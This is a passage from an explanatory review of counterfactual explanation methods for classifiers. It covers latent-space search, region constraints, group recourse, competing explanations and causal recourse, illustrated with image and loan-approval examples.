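Latent search, which is meant to prevent adversarial perturbations, sometimes fails to do so. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found that gradient descent in an autoencoder's latent space produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes to images. Their autoencoder reproduced images so well that it could probably reproduce an adversarial perturbation too.

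Adding a diffusion model and a filter produced more meaningful changes. For each part of the image, the filter compares the direction that improves the classifier's score with the direction that the diffusion model associates with the desired class. If the two differ too much, the algorithm ignores the classifier there. This removes noise, but it may also remove evidence of what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, which the diffusion model doesn't associate with horses, the filter might discard the change that would show the user this flaw. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a counterfactual that reveals such a flaw is more valuable than a better-looking one that hides it.

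Bender and colleagues also note that a realistic change can exploit a quirk of the classifier near one image. They train a smoother imitation of the classifier and use the imitation's gradients to change the image, but stop only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

To detect fragile counterfactuals, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) retrains the classifier and counts how many counterfactuals also change the retrained classifier's answer. Those that do probably don't depend on one set of weights. An auditor shouldn't discard the rest, because they may still reveal real faults in the deployed classifier.

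Latent search can also change too many features. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, looked for changes that would raise the predicted price of a used car. The absolute changes to all features added up to about 2.12 for both latent methods and 0.01 for the two methods that changed the features directly. Some of these sums are impossibly smaller than the straight-line distances reported for the same changes, so the reported figures can't all be right. It is still plausible that the latent methods changed the features more. Restoring the features to their original values one at a time would show which changes the new prediction depends on.

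### Changes that people misread

When a counterfactual changes many things at once, users may notice the change they expected and overlook the rest. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) warn of this confirmation bias in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. In their example, a method altered a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The method changed the head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A birdwatcher would probably attribute the new label to the feathers. The argument is convincing, but the researchers do not test it with users.

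A counterfactual explanation for an image can be restricted to changes inside a chosen patch. For example, if the patch covers only a bird's head, changes to a branch or caption elsewhere in the image can't have caused the classifier's new answer. The user still doesn't know which change to the head mattered, or whether the classifier relied on the head in the original photograph.

In one set of experiments, randomly chosen patches of irregular shape, covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image, could change the classifier's answer for 88 to 97 per cent of images, depending on the animals. Changing the answer with a particular patch is therefore weak evidence that this part of the image is special. Users should compare it with random patches of the same size and look at how large a change each one needs.

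For a group of images, an analyst could also show people the original and altered versions and ask them to list the differences, without telling them what the analyst suspects. If they mention the branch as often as the feathers, the analyst should edit each one separately and rerun the classifier.

### When the summary is wrong for a member

A change with 95 per cent coverage can still have no chance of working for a particular user. Suppose a group has 95 salaried and five self-employed applicants, and the change works for all the salaried applicants and none of the self-employed ones. An average can mislead in the same way, for example when the decoded effect of a latent step depends on the starting point.

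A shared change can also be too large for some members of a subgroup. The forest in the earlier example approves incomes from £45,000 to £60,000 with debts of up to £10,000. Someone who earns £27,000 and owes £8,000 would be approved after a rise of £18,000. Someone with the same debt and an income of £43,000 would earn £61,000 after that rise and be refused again, although a rise of £2,000 would have been enough.

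GLOBE-CE largely avoids this second problem by finding a separate length for each member, but it provides no counterfactual for members for whom no length works.

To check whether a group's suggested change works for a particular person, the analyst should run the model with that exact change applied to the person's data and give them the result instead of the group's coverage. The analyst should also describe the members for whom the change fails. If those members have something in common, they probably need a separate explanation.

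### Several explanations can be true at once

Altmeyer and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image that still looked like the 9. A method that minimises uncertainty returned something like an adversarial perturbation, and REVISE returned a recognisable 7. The classifier assigned all three a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't tell from validity which one explains the classifier best.

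Groups have the same problem. Four of the lender's original five applicants, A, B, C and E, would qualify if their incomes rose enough. They would also qualify if they cut their debts by £10,000, £2,000, £9,330 and £4,000 respectively. An analyst could truthfully report "earn more" or "owe less", and either explanation would cover all four.

Sometimes the omitted explanation is the important one. Bender and colleagues show a classifier that stops labeling a person as blond if their hair is darkened or if a beard is added. The first change is expected, but the second reveals a flaw. Their method therefore blocks directions it has already used and searches again. It usually found only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image, so users have little extra to read. Artelt and colleagues similarly exclude features from later searches. In Sobieski and colleagues' example of a cat and a tiger,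 changing either the paws or the snout was enough to change the prediction.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that when features are highly correlated, models that rely on quite different features can be equally accurate. For example, if income and education rise together, one lender's model might use income and another's education, and both might make the same share of correct decisions. An accurate explanation of one model would be wrong about the other, and neither explanation would show which feature helps people repay.

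Users should ask how many explanations the analyst found and how the analyst chose which to report. To check whether an explanation applies to only one model, the analyst can retrain the model with different random starting weights and repeat the search. If some versions use income and others use education, the lender shouldn't present either as the reason people repay.

### The model's answer and the world

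A user can't tell from a counterfactual explanation what would happen if somebody tried to make the change it describes. Suppose a model predicts that a cow will fall ill because her white blood-cell count is high. A drug that lowered the count without treating the infection would make the prediction more favorable, but the cow would be just as sick.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that changes to features often don't correspond to clear actions in the real world. An action that changes one feature may also change others. For example, applicant A earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and would qualify with an income of £45,000. If A has to borrow £4,000 for a car to get to a job that pays that much, the debt rises to £14,000 and the score is 24, so the lender refuses again, even though A followed the advice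 and the explanation was correct about the model.

Researchers who study causal recourse accept this criticism and recommend actions instead of altered inputs. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) use equations that describe how features affect one another to find the easiest action that leads to the desired answer, counting the action's effects on other features. Suppose every extra £1,000 of income lets A pay off £200 of debt. Each £1,000 then adds 1.3 points to the score instead of 1, so A needs only about £11,540 more instead of the £15,000 given by the ordinary counterfactual explanation.

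This reply works if the equations are right, but the approach assumes that the causal structure is known, as Altmeyer and colleagues note. Data alone often can't reveal that structure. For example, income and debt could be correlated because higher earners pay off their debts or because people with few debts find better jobs. Groups make the assumption harder to satisfy because the same action can change members' inputs in different ways. One member may use a pay rise to clear a debt, while another has to borrow for a car.

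Even recourse that works may not improve what the lender cares about. If opening a savings account raises the score only because careful people tend to have one, applicants who open an empty account will get loans without becoming more likely to repay.

Before giving advice to a group, an analyst can name a concrete action, ask people who know the setting which features it would change, and run all those changes through the model together. If the answer depends on a doubtful causal assumption, the analyst should repeat the test without it. The analyst would have to follow people who take the action to learn whether their features change as expected and, in the lender's case, whether they repay.
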